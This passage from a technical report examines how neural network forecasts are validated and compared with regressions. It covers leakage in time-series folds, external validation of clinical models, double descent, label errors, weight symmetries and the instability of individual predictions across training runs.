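When patients arrive independently of one another, analysts often validate the model with k-fold cross-validation. They divide the records at random into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

With monthly data, random folds have the same fault as a random split. Unemployment changes slowly, so a network trained on May and July 1990 can predict June by interpolating between them. Christensen and colleagues rejected random folds for this reason. Chi and colleagues used Campbell and Thompson's month-by-month method, refitting their networks from January 1980 onwards. They chose the network size and the penalty using the forecasts through 1999, then kept those choices fixed for the later years.

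Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, measured how much a model's accuracy is overstated when information leaks into it that a real forecast would not have. They predicted which of 3,058 American counties would see income per head fall in a given year, using data from 2000 to 2019. Some models had leaks because they split county-years at random between training and testing, or used predictors from the same year as the outcome. Others used only past information. For random forests, which average many decision trees, the mean AUC was 0.759 with leaks and 0.708 without. For 2009, the year of the Great Recession, it was 0.692 with leaks and 0.442 without. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so the leaks made a useless forecast for that year look moderately good.

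These were tree models, but the fault is in the design of the test, so it affects networks too. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examined LSTMs, networks that process a sequence of past values one at a time. If the analyst cuts the series into overlapping windows before splitting it, some training windows contain values from the test period. Ten-fold cross-validation was the most vulnerable design, and in some settings the leak distorted its measured error by more than 20.5%.

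Preparing the data can also leak information. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists smoothing and rescaling among the causes, since subtracting the average of the entire series from each month puts information from later months into earlier ones. Statistical agencies also revise their figures after publication, so a test on today's version of the 1990 data gives the model numbers that nobody had in 1990. Chi and colleagues say their test does not account for revisions or publication delays.

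*Forecasting* (2020) reports that random folds can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values. This exception to the rule does not cover a network with 130 different economic series as inputs.

### Clinical data need a test at other hospitals

Patients come in groups, such as hospitals, but have no natural order of this kind. The Tehran records came from six hospitals, and a random split almost certainly put patients from every hospital into both the training and the test data. The resulting AUC estimates performance on new patients at those six hospitals. Training on five hospitals and testing on the sixth would give a doctor elsewhere a more relevant estimate.

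Images from one patient can also form a group. The studies in the review *Radiology artificial intelligence* had about four images per patient on average. If an analyst splits the data by image rather than by patient, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well by recognising individual anatomy.

The loss of accuracy at other hospitals varies a lot. In the radiology review, 77 studies allowed a direct comparison, and performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of intensive care models, found that the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients, and that only a third of the studies had tested on any. Possible reasons include different laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical routines. *A practical guide to the implementation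 of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which almost a quarter of deep learning studies lost more than 0.10.

Larger networks don't solve the problem. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine deep networks that detect heart murmurs had AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.90 on their own data, and one with 30 million parameters did no better than one with about a million. Results on outside recordings differed sharply from these.

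The methods in the previous subsection also cannot replace an outside test. *A prediction model for platinum-resistant recurrence of ovarian cancer* describes a model built on data from 214 patients at one centre, using dropout, a weight penalty, early stopping and a split by patient. The paper still rightly calls the lack of outside validation the study's most critical limitation. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in those patients' data. But a habit of the centre, such as ordering a certain scan only for the sickest patients, creates a real pattern in its records, and internal checks cannot show whether that pattern holds elsewhere.

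Some models do work well outside the setting where they were trained. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, one model's AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 on patients from another clinic. Another model's AUC was similar on inside and outside patients (0.849 and 0.861), but it was poorly calibrated on the outside patients, so a test elsewhere has to check the predicted risks as well as the ranking.

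### Double descent

In the classical account of overfitting, a model's error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as the model gains parameters. The error first falls, because the model captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it fits noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to cases in which the error falls again when the number of parameters grows far beyond the number of observations, which they named double descent. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), physicists and statisticians had known of the effect for about three decades, and it also occurs in linear models.

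The peak tends to sit near the interpolation threshold, which *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) defines as the point where the number of parameters equals the number of observations. To see why, suppose that an outcome is unrelated to every input and the best prediction is always 0, and that the training data consist of one patient whose outcome happened to be 0.5.

If the training data contain one patient, whose outcome was 0.5, a model with no inputs that predicts 0 is still right for a new patient. A model with one input, outcome = b·x, has one parameter to fit to one observation. If x was 0.1 for the training patient, an exact fit requires b = 5, so the model predicts 5 for a new patient with x = 1. If the model also has a second input, which was 1 for the training patient, infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.05 and 0.50,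 which gives a prediction of about 0.54 for a new patient with a value of 1 on both inputs.

The error rose from 0 to 5, then fell to 0.54. At the threshold only one solution fits the training data exactly, and it can have huge coefficients wherever those data hardly vary. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) attributes the peak to this instability. Beyond the threshold there are many exact solutions, and choosing one with small coefficients limits the error. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the smallest solution without an explicit penalty on large weights.

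Curth and Jeffares (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent arises partly from plotting error against the raw number of parameters. The two-input model above has more parameters than the one-input model, but the rule for choosing among its solutions leaves it less freedom. When they instead plotted error against the effective number of parameters used on new cases, the curves for linear regression, trees and boosting became U-shaped.

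Double descent has limited practical importance for this kind of forecasting. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the effect is no longer expected when regularisation, such as early stopping, is well tuned. Even when test error falls a second time, it may not fall below its first minimum or below the error of a model without inputs, as the example shows. In the unemployment data, the first training window of Chi and colleagues held about 240 months, while a network with 130 inputs and one layer of eight hidden units has 1,057 parameters. Networks of this size are well past the threshold, yet without a penalty they did worse than a constant. Some economists report gains from very large models of stock returns, which a later section examines.

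### Outcomes as recorded

The loss is calculated from the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. Suppose the patient with both markers died, but a clerk recorded that the patient survived. The error is then 0.731 − 0 = 0.731 instead of −0.269. Every gradient changes sign and is 2.7 times as large, so the step that should have raised the predicted risk to 82.8% lowers it to 38.4%.

Random errors in the recorded outcomes, in both directions, mostly make the predictions less definite, while systematic errors shift them. A hospital might record one death in ten as a discharge, perhaps because those patients died after a transfer. If the true risk of death with both markers is 73.1%, only 65.8% of these patients are recorded as dying, and the cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts 65.8%. More patients and better regularisation bring the prediction closer to this wrong number. Labels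 can also reflect human judgements, as in a small clinical network examined in a later section.

Validation doesn't reveal the problem if the test records contain the same errors. On such records, a prediction of 65.8% would look perfectly calibrated, and a prediction of 73.1%, the true risk, would look too high.

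## How accurate networks are against simpler models

The marker network beats a logistic regression because the example contains a strong interaction. Real records may contain only weak interactions, or too few cases for a network to learn them. The evidence differs between tabular hospital data, stock returns and macroeconomic series, so this section covers them separately.

### Clinical tables

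Eftekhar and colleagues fitted a network with 15 hidden units and a logistic regression to each of their 1,000 random splits of the Tehran records. On the test patients, the network's average AUC was 0.965, against 0.954 for the regression, and the network had the higher AUC in 78% of the splits. But when both models predicted death for every patient with an estimated risk above 50%, the regression was correct for 96.4% of patients and the network for 95.1%, a difference of five or six patients in a test set of 432.

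They also compared calibration with the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which measures the gap between predicted and actual deaths in ten groups of patients sorted by predicted risk. Lower values are better. The network averaged 42 and the regression 53, but analysts usually reject a model's calibration when the statistic exceeds about 16, so on average both models failed.

The differences had tiny p-values, but the 1,000 splits all used the same 1,271 patients, so they are not independent experiments and provide little evidence about patients at other hospitals. They are more useful for showing the risk of relying on a single split, as most researchers did at the time. The regression ranked patients better than the network in 22% of the splits. Sargent's earlier review of 28 studies found that the network did better in ten, the regression did better in four, and the two performed similarly in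 the other 14.

Issitt, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2022), in *Classification Performance of Neural Networks Versus Logistic Regression Models*, collected 21 medical studies that had fitted both a neural network and a logistic regression to the same data. The network had the higher AUC in 13 studies, the regression had the higher AUC in two, and six were ties. On average, the networks' AUC was 0.03 higher (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.06).

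This average is less impressive when the studies are compared by size. If hidden layers were finding real patterns that a regression can't express, the networks' advantage should grow with the number of patients, but in this review it shrinks. The 12 studies with fewer than 500 patients show an average gain of 0.04, and the four with more than 10,000 show an average loss of 0.02. In the largest study, on pancreatic cancer in 1.36 million people with diabetes, the regression had an AUC of 0.73 and the network had 0.61. Four studies are too few to establish a trend, but the gains in small samples are the least reliable, because small studies give the noisiest AUCs and researchers may be less inclined to write up a small study in which the new method lost.

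In *Association of white matter hyperintensity with systemic inflammation markers and cognitive assessments*, Gao, Lv and colleagues (2025) predicted which of 327 patients had moderate or severe white matter damage on a brain scan. A network with three hidden units and a logistic regression used the same six inputs, and both had an AUC of 0.81 in ten-fold cross-validation. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had chosen the inputs by logistic regression, which would tend to discard any input that matters only in combination with another. They had also used all 327 patients to choose the inputs, so information from the test folds influenced the choice.

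*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies, published up to mid-2023, that used machine learning to predict patient outcomes after surgery. Of these, 77 used neural networks, mostly simple ones. Only 39 of the 190 reported calibration, and 118 used data from a single centre.

The lack of calibration checks is worrying because, when a complication is rare, analysts in the same studies often add extra patients with the complication, some of them artificial, to the training data. If 5% of patients have the complication and the analyst adds cases until half of them do, a patient whose true risk is 5% gets a predicted risk of about 50%, unless someone corrects the output afterwards. This error doesn't affect the AUC, because the ranking of patients stays the same.

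Neither Eftekhar and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested their models on patients from other hospitals, so it is mostly unknown whether a gain of 0.03 would hold elsewhere. Moving a model to another hospital can lower its accuracy by more than choosing a network over a regression raises it, since the intensive care models in the previous section often lost 0.05 to 0.1. A hospital that wants better predictions would probably gain more by refitting a regression to its own patients.

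### Monthly returns on thousands of stocks

Stock returns are much harder to predict than deaths, but the datasets are far larger. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) used the monthly returns of almost 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. Each row had 920 inputs: 94 company characteristics (such as size and recent returns), the same 94 multiplied by each of eight economic indicators, and 74 industry labels. They trained the models on data up to 1974, validated them on the next 12 years, and tested them on 1987 to 2016, refitting them every year.

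The networks had one to five hidden layers, with 32 units in the first layer and half as many in each layer as in the one before. Gu, Kelly and Xiu used early stopping and a weight penalty, and averaged the forecasts of networks trained from several random seeds. The table gives the out-of-sample R² in percent for all stocks and for the 1,000 largest each month.

| Model | All stocks | Largest 1,000 |
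|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 920 inputs | −3.46 | −11.28 |
| Least squares, 3 inputs | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Penalised linear regression | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Regression on principal components | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Network, 2 hidden layers | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40 | 0.70 |
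| Network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Principal components are a few weighted averages that summarise the 920 inputs. Gradient boosting builds a forecast from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier trees left.

Networks predict most accurately, and adding layers stops helping after the third. But the differences between the better models are small compared with the noise. Gu, Kelly and Xiu compared each pair of models using a statistic that should exceed about 2 to count as good evidence of a difference. The three-layer network scores 2.13 against the regression with three inputs, but only 1.19 against the regression on principal components, 0.59 against the one-layer network and 0.37 against the random forest. So the thirty-year test gives good evidence that a network beats a crude linear model, weak evidence that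 it beats a careful one, and even weaker evidence for the ranking of depths.

The gain seems to come from interactions between inputs. One of the other models let each input have a curved effect but allowed no interactions beyond the products already in the table. Its R² was 0.19%, hardly better than that of the straight-line models, whereas trees and networks, which find interactions by themselves, reached 0.33% or more. One interaction in the three-layer network involves company size. The network predicts the strongest recovery after a bad month for small companies, and for large companies it mainly predicts a fall after a good month.

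### Residual networks and the question of depth

Adding layers should never hurt in principle, because an extra layer could simply pass its input on unchanged. In practice, training often fails to find this solution. Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, tried a remedy from image recognition. In a plain network, each layer replaces the output of the layer before it. In a residual network, each added block computes only a correction:

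new values = old values + correction

If the correction is zero, the block changes nothing, so a deep network can keep what a shallow one has already learned.

Peng and Wang compared plain and residual networks with up to 20 hidden layers on American stocks, and tested them on returns from 1987 to 2023. One plain and residual pair followed the network design of Gu, Kelly and Xiu. The other used settings adapted to noisy financial data, with dropout and a different unit normalisation and weight penalty. Each month, Peng and Wang ranked the stocks by forecast, bought the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth. The table shows this strategy's average annual Sharpe ratio.

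| Hidden layers | Original, plain | Original, residual | Adapted, plain | Adapted, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 6–10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| 11–20 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 2.07 |

Plain networks get worse with depth, and some deep ones gave every stock the same forecast. The residual connection prevents this. With the adapted settings, depth raises the Sharpe ratio from 1.92 to 2.07, an increase that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Peng and Wang reasonably present depth as a source of economic value, but the adapted settings added far more, roughly doubling the Sharpe ratio of shallow networks from 0.94 to 1.84. All four models are networks, so the comparison doesn't show how a well-tuned regression or boosted trees would do on the same data.

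With less data, adding hidden layers stops improving predictions sooner. Lai (2025), in *Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models in Asset Pricing*, studied 420 large American companies, using the returns on 182 portfolios as inputs. Networks with two or three hidden layers predicted best. The sample included only companies with data for the whole period, so it left out any that went bankrupt during it.

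A network can be made larger by adding width as well as depth. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether very wide models with random features forecast the whole market better.

### Macroeconomic forecasts

Macroeconomic datasets have one row per month or quarter, so a few hundred rows at most. Chi and colleagues tested whether nonlinearity helped their unemployment network by replacing its activation functions with linear ones, which turns the network into a penalised linear regression. The forecasts were nearly identical. For the 95th percentile of next month's change in unemployment, the network's loss in the test years was 29% below that of a constant forecast, and the linear version's was 28% below at the same degree of shrinkage. So the gain came from using many inputs with heavy shrinkage, and the hidden layers added almost nothing.

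In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) compared a wider range of models on quarterly American data. The benchmark was an autoregression, a linear regression of each variable on its own last four values. The other models included a feedforward network, a random forest, and LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. They also included TabPFN, a network for tables of data that Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022.

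TabPFN's developers train it once, on a huge number of artificial tables. A user then gives it the training records and the new cases together, and it returns predictions without changing its weights, unlike the other networks in this report. What it learned from the artificial tables could help when the user's own table is small. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported that a second version beat tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

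Goulet Coulombe's model, LGB+, modifies boosted trees. At each step it tests a small tree and a linear term in one input, and adds whichever predicts better on held-out records.

The table averages the models' errors over forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead for unemployment, GDP, industrial production, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates. A value of 1 means the same error as the autoregression, and lower is better. (It leaves out inflation, for which Goulet Coulombe used a specially structured network that a later section describes.)

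| Model | 2007–2019 | 2021 or 2022 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| LightGBM | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| LGB+ | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| TabPFN | 0.96 | 1.09 |

Before the pandemic, the network was on average exactly as accurate as an autoregression on four past values. TabPFN and the random forest were slightly more accurate. After the pandemic, every model in the table did worse on average than the autoregression, but this period has only 13 to 17 quarters, so one bad episode can dominate the average. A later section covers such episodes.

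Some gains were also much larger than average. For unemployment one quarter ahead in the earlier period, LGB+ had an error of 0.67, compared with 0.94 for the network, 0.86 for LightGBM and 0.84 for TabPFN. Most of that gain came from the straight-line terms. For example, new claims for unemployment benefit precede measured unemployment almost by definition, and a straight line describes such a link more simply than a tree or a hidden layer can.

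Boosted trees have long been the strongest general method for tabular data in machine learning competitions and benchmarks, and TabPFN is now a serious rival on small datasets. Goulet Coulombe doubts that the dominance of trees carries over to macroeconomic forecasting, and the results in the table support that doubt. The evidence for TabPFN is only a little stronger. Its average error before the pandemic was 4% below the autoregression's, but it did worse than the autoregression on industrial production at every horizon in both periods.

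### Why hidden layers often have little to add

Many tables already contain the kind of variable that a hidden layer would otherwise have to construct. Doctors designed the consciousness and injury severity scores in the Tehran data so that patients get steadily sicker along the scale. The injury score combines injuries to different parts of the body into one number. A hidden unit that did the same from a list of injuries would be valuable, but here the network receives the score already computed, and the remaining calculation is close to a weighted sum. Images are different because a single pixel carries almost no information about a patient. Issitt and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to structured data and exclude tasks such as reading scans or heart traces.

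Small samples make it hard to find whatever structure is left. About 63 of the 839 training patients in Tehran died. Suppose that 20 patients share an unusual combination of inputs and have a true risk of death of 15%, twice the average. On average, three of them would die. But a group of 20 patients with the ordinary risk of 7.5% has three or more deaths about 19% of the time. A network can separate out hundreds of such groups, so many will look high-risk by chance. Regularisation that stops the network from fitting those groups will also stop it from fitting the real one.

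A noisy outcome has the same effect as a small sample. In simulations, Goulet Coulombe varied the number of training rows from 250 to 1,000 and the signal's variance from half to twice that of the noise. When the true relation was linear, least squares clearly beat the flexible methods. When it was part linear and part curved, with few rows and a weak signal, only LGB+ beat least squares. The random forest and LightGBM caught up as the data grew or the noise fell. When the relation was strongly curved, least squares did badly.

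A large enough dataset can make up for much of the noise in stock returns. The signal is tiny, but with an average of more than 6,200 stocks a month over 60 years, the three-layer network picked up effects that the penalised linear model missed. In the network, a company that falls from the middle of the size ranking to the 20th percentile has an expected return about 2.4 percentage points a year higher, whereas the linear model shows no relation between size and return. Because stocks rise and fall together, these observations are less informative than their number suggests, but there are still far more of them than any macroeconomist has.

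### What a fair comparison would look like

Defenders of simple models complain that papers often compare a carefully tuned network with a careless regression. Least squares with 920 inputs and no penalty, for example, is a weak baseline. The three-layer network in the table above beats it by 3.86 points, but beats regression on principal components by only 0.14. The best-known evidence for the complaint is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues of 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning methods, including networks, in 71 clinical studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale of the AUC, roughly the difference between 0.80 and 0.85. Much of the advantage seems to have come from flaws in the testing.

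Supporters of networks can argue that many comparisons put the network at a disadvantage instead. Eftekhar and colleagues reduced blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate to yes-or-no values for both models, so a hidden layer could not find any curve in their effects. Gao and colleagues used a regression to choose the inputs. Many clinical studies also trained one small network from one seed, so they missed the gain from averaging that Christensen and colleagues measured. Peng and Wang's results also support this argument, since networks of the same depth had a Sharpe ratio of 0.94 with one recipe and 1.84 with another.

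In a fair comparison, the network and the regression should get the same inputs in their original form and the same tuning effort on validation data. The regression should also have a penalty and include curves and interactions where doctors or economists expect them. On present evidence, it would be surprising for a network to beat such a regression on a small clinical dataset, but not on a large dataset of stock returns.

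The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. Gu, Kelly and Xiu compare their forecasts with a forecast of zero. If they had used each stock's past average, which is a worse forecast, the monthly R² of every method would have been about three percentage points higher, several times any difference between the good models. Peng and Wang drop the most extreme forecasts and rescale the rest before computing R², so their figures can't be compared with anyone else's. Lai corrected an earlier version because a standard software function had used the wrong average in the denominator of R², which made the networks look worse than they were.

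In medicine, comparing models by AUC alone can hide what a hidden layer contributes. In the example with two yes-or-no markers, the best logistic regression predicted the wrong risks but ranked the patients in exactly the right order, so it had the same AUC as the marker network, 0.84.

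## Why the same data can yield different weights

Training a network twice on the same records usually produces different weights, for two reasons. Different weights can compute exactly the same predictions, and networks that make different predictions can fit the data equally well. Similarly, the marker network and its best logistic regression had the same AUC but gave the same patient different risks. Ordinary regression avoids the problem of different weights computing the same predictions, though its coefficients can be unstable too.

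### Different weights, identical predictions

The log-odds in the marker network are −3 + h1 + 2·h2. Swapping the two hidden units only changes the order of the sum, so every prediction stays the same. In the stored list of weights, however, the first unit's bias changes from 0 to −1 and its output weight from 1 to 2.

ReLU units allow another change. Multiplying z by a positive number multiplies ReLU(z) by the same number, so a larger weight into a unit can be offset by a smaller weight out of it:

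2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) = 0.2·ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10) = 200·ReLU(0.01·x1 + 0.01·x2 − 0.01)

The weight from the first marker into this unit is 1, 10 or 0.01, and any other positive number would work too.

With tanh units even the sign is arbitrary, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example:

0.8·tanh(0.5·x − 1) = −0.8·tanh(−0.5·x + 1)

If x is age, one version of the network has a positive weight on age and the other a negative one, yet both predict the same risk for any given patient.

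The eight tanh units in a hidden layer can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. Each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights can also all switch sign together, which gives 2^8 = 256 combinations. So 40,320 × 256 = 10,321,920 different sets of weights compute the same function. With several hidden layers, the numbers of orders multiply, a result that *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and Chen and colleagues (1993). Gu, Kelly and Xiu's stock network, with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, has about 2 × 10^53 orders. A ReLU network has infinitely many equivalents, because a unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

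*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists reordering, sign flips and rescaling as the ways networks with the same architecture can have different weights but compute the same function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies when a ReLU network's function determines its weights, which is possible only up to reordering and rescaling. Some weight values allow further variation. If a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If two units have identical incoming weights, output weights of 1 and 1 give the same predictions as 5 and −3. Networks with more units than they need are likely to come close to such cases.

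Equivalent versions of a network have the same loss on the training data, so the random starting weights determine which one the analyst gets. A penalty on large weights fixes the scale, but the scale depends on the penalty. With the same patients, the sum of squared weights for the second marker unit is smallest when both incoming weights are about 1.19 and the output weight is about 1.68, while the sum of absolute weights is smallest when both incoming weights are 1 and the output weight is 2. Neither penalty fixes the order of the units.

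Least squares regression has one best solution unless an input is an exact weighted sum of the others, so two analysts with the same records and inputs get the same coefficient for age. In a neural network, the data do not determine a single value for the weight from age into hidden unit 3.

Some combinations of weights stay the same when hidden units are reordered, rescaled or flipped in sign. One is the sum, across units, of the incoming weight from the first marker times the output weight. In the marker network this sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. For patients whose marker values activate both units, it is the slope of the log-odds with respect to the first marker, so it describes the network's predictions.

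These equivalences also make it wrong to average weights across training runs. Averaging the marker network with its reordered copy, weight by weight, gives two identical units and this formula:

log-odds = −3 + 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

The two networks gave the same prediction for every patient, but averaging their weights produces a network that predicts a risk of 18.2% instead of 11.9% with one marker, and 81.8% instead of 73.1% with both. Averaging the predictions, as Christensen and colleagues did, avoids this error. Comparing weights requires first matching up the hidden units, which is also a problem when a language model reads a small clinical network whose units have been shuffled.

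### Equal accuracy, different predictions

The next change to the marker network alters the function itself. Replace 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), so that the extra risk starts later and rises faster:

log-odds = −3 + ReLU(x1 + x2) + 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

With yes-or-no markers, the new network gives the same risks as the old one. With graded markers, their risks can differ, as those of the old network and the regression with a product term did. For a patient with 0.75 on both markers, the old network gives log-odds of −0.5 and a risk of 38%, while the new one gives log-odds of −1.5 and a risk of 18%. Any starting point between 1 and 2 would work with a suitable output weight, so infinitely many networks give the same risks for every patient with yes-or-no markers but can give different risks for this one.

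Graded records could settle this disagreement, whereas no data could distinguish two orderings of the units. Settling it might take many patients. Among ten people with 0.75 on both markers, the old network predicts about four deaths and the new one about two. If the old network were right, two or fewer would still die about one time in five.

Statisticians knew that different models can fit the same data equally well long before the current interest in neural networks. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Steyerberg and colleagues reported in 2005 that equally valid logistic regressions gave different predictions of death after a heart attack. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues introduced the term underspecification for when a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They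 were concerned that these models could behave differently once in use.

### How much one patient's risk can move

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the disagreement patient by patient. They simulated patients from a logistic regression with five inputs, two of them irrelevant, and trained each model 100 times. One experiment used a new sample of patients for each run, while the other kept the same patients and changed only the random seed. They then recorded the predicted risks of 10,000 test patients.

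The models performed almost equally well on the usual measures. With 5,000 training patients, every model's average accuracy was between 74.0% and 74.3%. The table shows how much a single patient's 100 predictions varied, for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. Each figure is the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 95% of the predictions.

| Model | New sample of 500 | New sample of 5,000 | New seed, 500 | New seed, 5,000 |
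|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact solution | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, mini-batch training | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Network, one layer of 40 units | 38.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Network, two layers of 180 units | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

With 500 training patients, the larger network could give the same person a risk of 20% or 69%, depending on which patients were in the sample. Changing only the random seed moved the prediction by up to 14 percentage points. Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of a new sample, but this is too strong for the small samples, where the seed's effect was 28% as large for both networks. With 5,000 patients, it was 54% to 60% as large.

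They attribute the seed's effect mainly to the many solutions open to an overparameterised network, but the second row of the table complicates that explanation. A logistic regression has only one best solution, yet its predictions still varied by 8 to 11 points under mini-batch training. With 5,000 patients, they varied more than the networks' predictions did. Part of the spread must therefore come from training that stops near the best solution without reaching it, and a smaller learning rate or longer training might reduce that part. The simulation also favoured the regression, because the formula that generated the data had nearly the same form as the regression and left little extra structure for hidden layers to capture.

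A doctor may care more about whether the decision changes. Miller and Blume set a threshold near 53% and compared pairs of runs that differed only in the seed. When a network was trained on 500 patients, the two runs' predictions for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50% fell on opposite sides of the threshold 6% to 8% of the time. This almost never happened for patients whose risk was far from the threshold.

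They also used real records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The networks' predicted risks were again less stable than those from logistic regression. The predictions varied most for patients whose risk was well above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so most of this variation would not have changed a treatment decision.

The choice of method matters as well as the seed. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model, each with the same six inputs, to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep leg vein. Ultrasound confirmed a clot in 19%. Ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and a network with one hidden layer all had an AUC of 0.84. One patient's estimated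 risk was 2.8% in the penalised regression, 1.1% in the ordinary regression and 1.2% in the network. Only the penalised regression put this patient above the 2% threshold for concern, so it would have led to a different decision from the other two.

At this threshold, Yusufujiang and colleagues report that the ordinary regression caught 98% of the clots and the network 82%. In a group with 1,146 clots, the regression would miss roughly 20 and the network roughly 200. They also describe both models as well calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with the network's figures. About 5% of the patients below its threshold had a clot, although their predicted risks were supposedly all under 2%. Either the network underestimated low risks or the figures come from a different threshold. Yusufujiang and colleagues tested the models on the same patients they used to fit them, so the differences on new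 patients could be larger or smaller.

Training on more patients reduces this disagreement but does not eliminate it. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 59,400 ovarian cancer models applied to the same 100 patients. Larger training samples considerably reduced the variation due to sampling, but the variation due to modelling choices and to differences in how and where the data were measured remained large.

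### Why a tie in accuracy says little about agreement

Suppose the best possible forecast has a root-mean-square error of 1, and a second forecast differs from it by 0.1, also in root-mean-square terms, in a direction unrelated to the error. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so the root-mean-square error rises by only 0.5%. Two forecasts can differ from the best one in opposite directions and have the same error. The noisier the outcome, the more such forecasts can disagree.

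In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in forecasts of how much the share prices of S&P 500 companies would fluctuate the next day. They combined four types of network with three optimisers (the procedures that update the weights): plain mini-batch gradient descent, Adam, and Muon, a recent method that adjusts whole tables of weights together. They trained each of the 12 combinations with 13 seeds and tested it on 564,795 observations.

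A statistical test could not distinguish between the two combinations' errors in 59 of the 66 possible pairs. A linear regression on average volatility over the past week, month and quarter had a lower error than any of the networks.

Cortesi and colleagues started different optimisers from identical weights and trained with the data in the same order, to separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the seed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions from two optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimiser alone. The distance between the two optimisers' predictions was 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while their errors differed by less than 0.7%, as the arithmetic above would lead us to expect.

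Differences of this size are modest for a single forecast but can add up in trading. Two feedforward networks, used to rank stocks by expected volatility, produced portfolios with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411. The first required trading 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the second 10.5%. The ratios exclude trading costs, which would lower the first ratio more, and the period included some of the networks' training data.

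### Correlated inputs in an ordinary regression

A regression coefficient has one best value for a given dataset, but another sample from the same population can give a very different one. This happens when two inputs carry almost the same information, such as two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart.

Suppose two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and each has a true coefficient of 0.5. The outcome also has noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 patients, the standard error of each coefficient would be 0.1 if the inputs were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 0.71, and each estimate has about a one in four chance of being negative. The sum of the two coefficients, whose true value is 1, still has a standard error of 0.1. The combined effect can be estimated precisely because the inputs usually rise together, but the separate effects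 can't, because very few patients have one input high without the other.

The general formula for the variance of a coefficient in a regression with standardised inputs is:

variance = (noise variance / number of observations) × 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² measures how well the other inputs predict this one, and the last factor is the variance inflation factor. In the example, R² is 0.99², or about 0.98, and the factor is about 50. Analysts often treat values above 10 as a warning.

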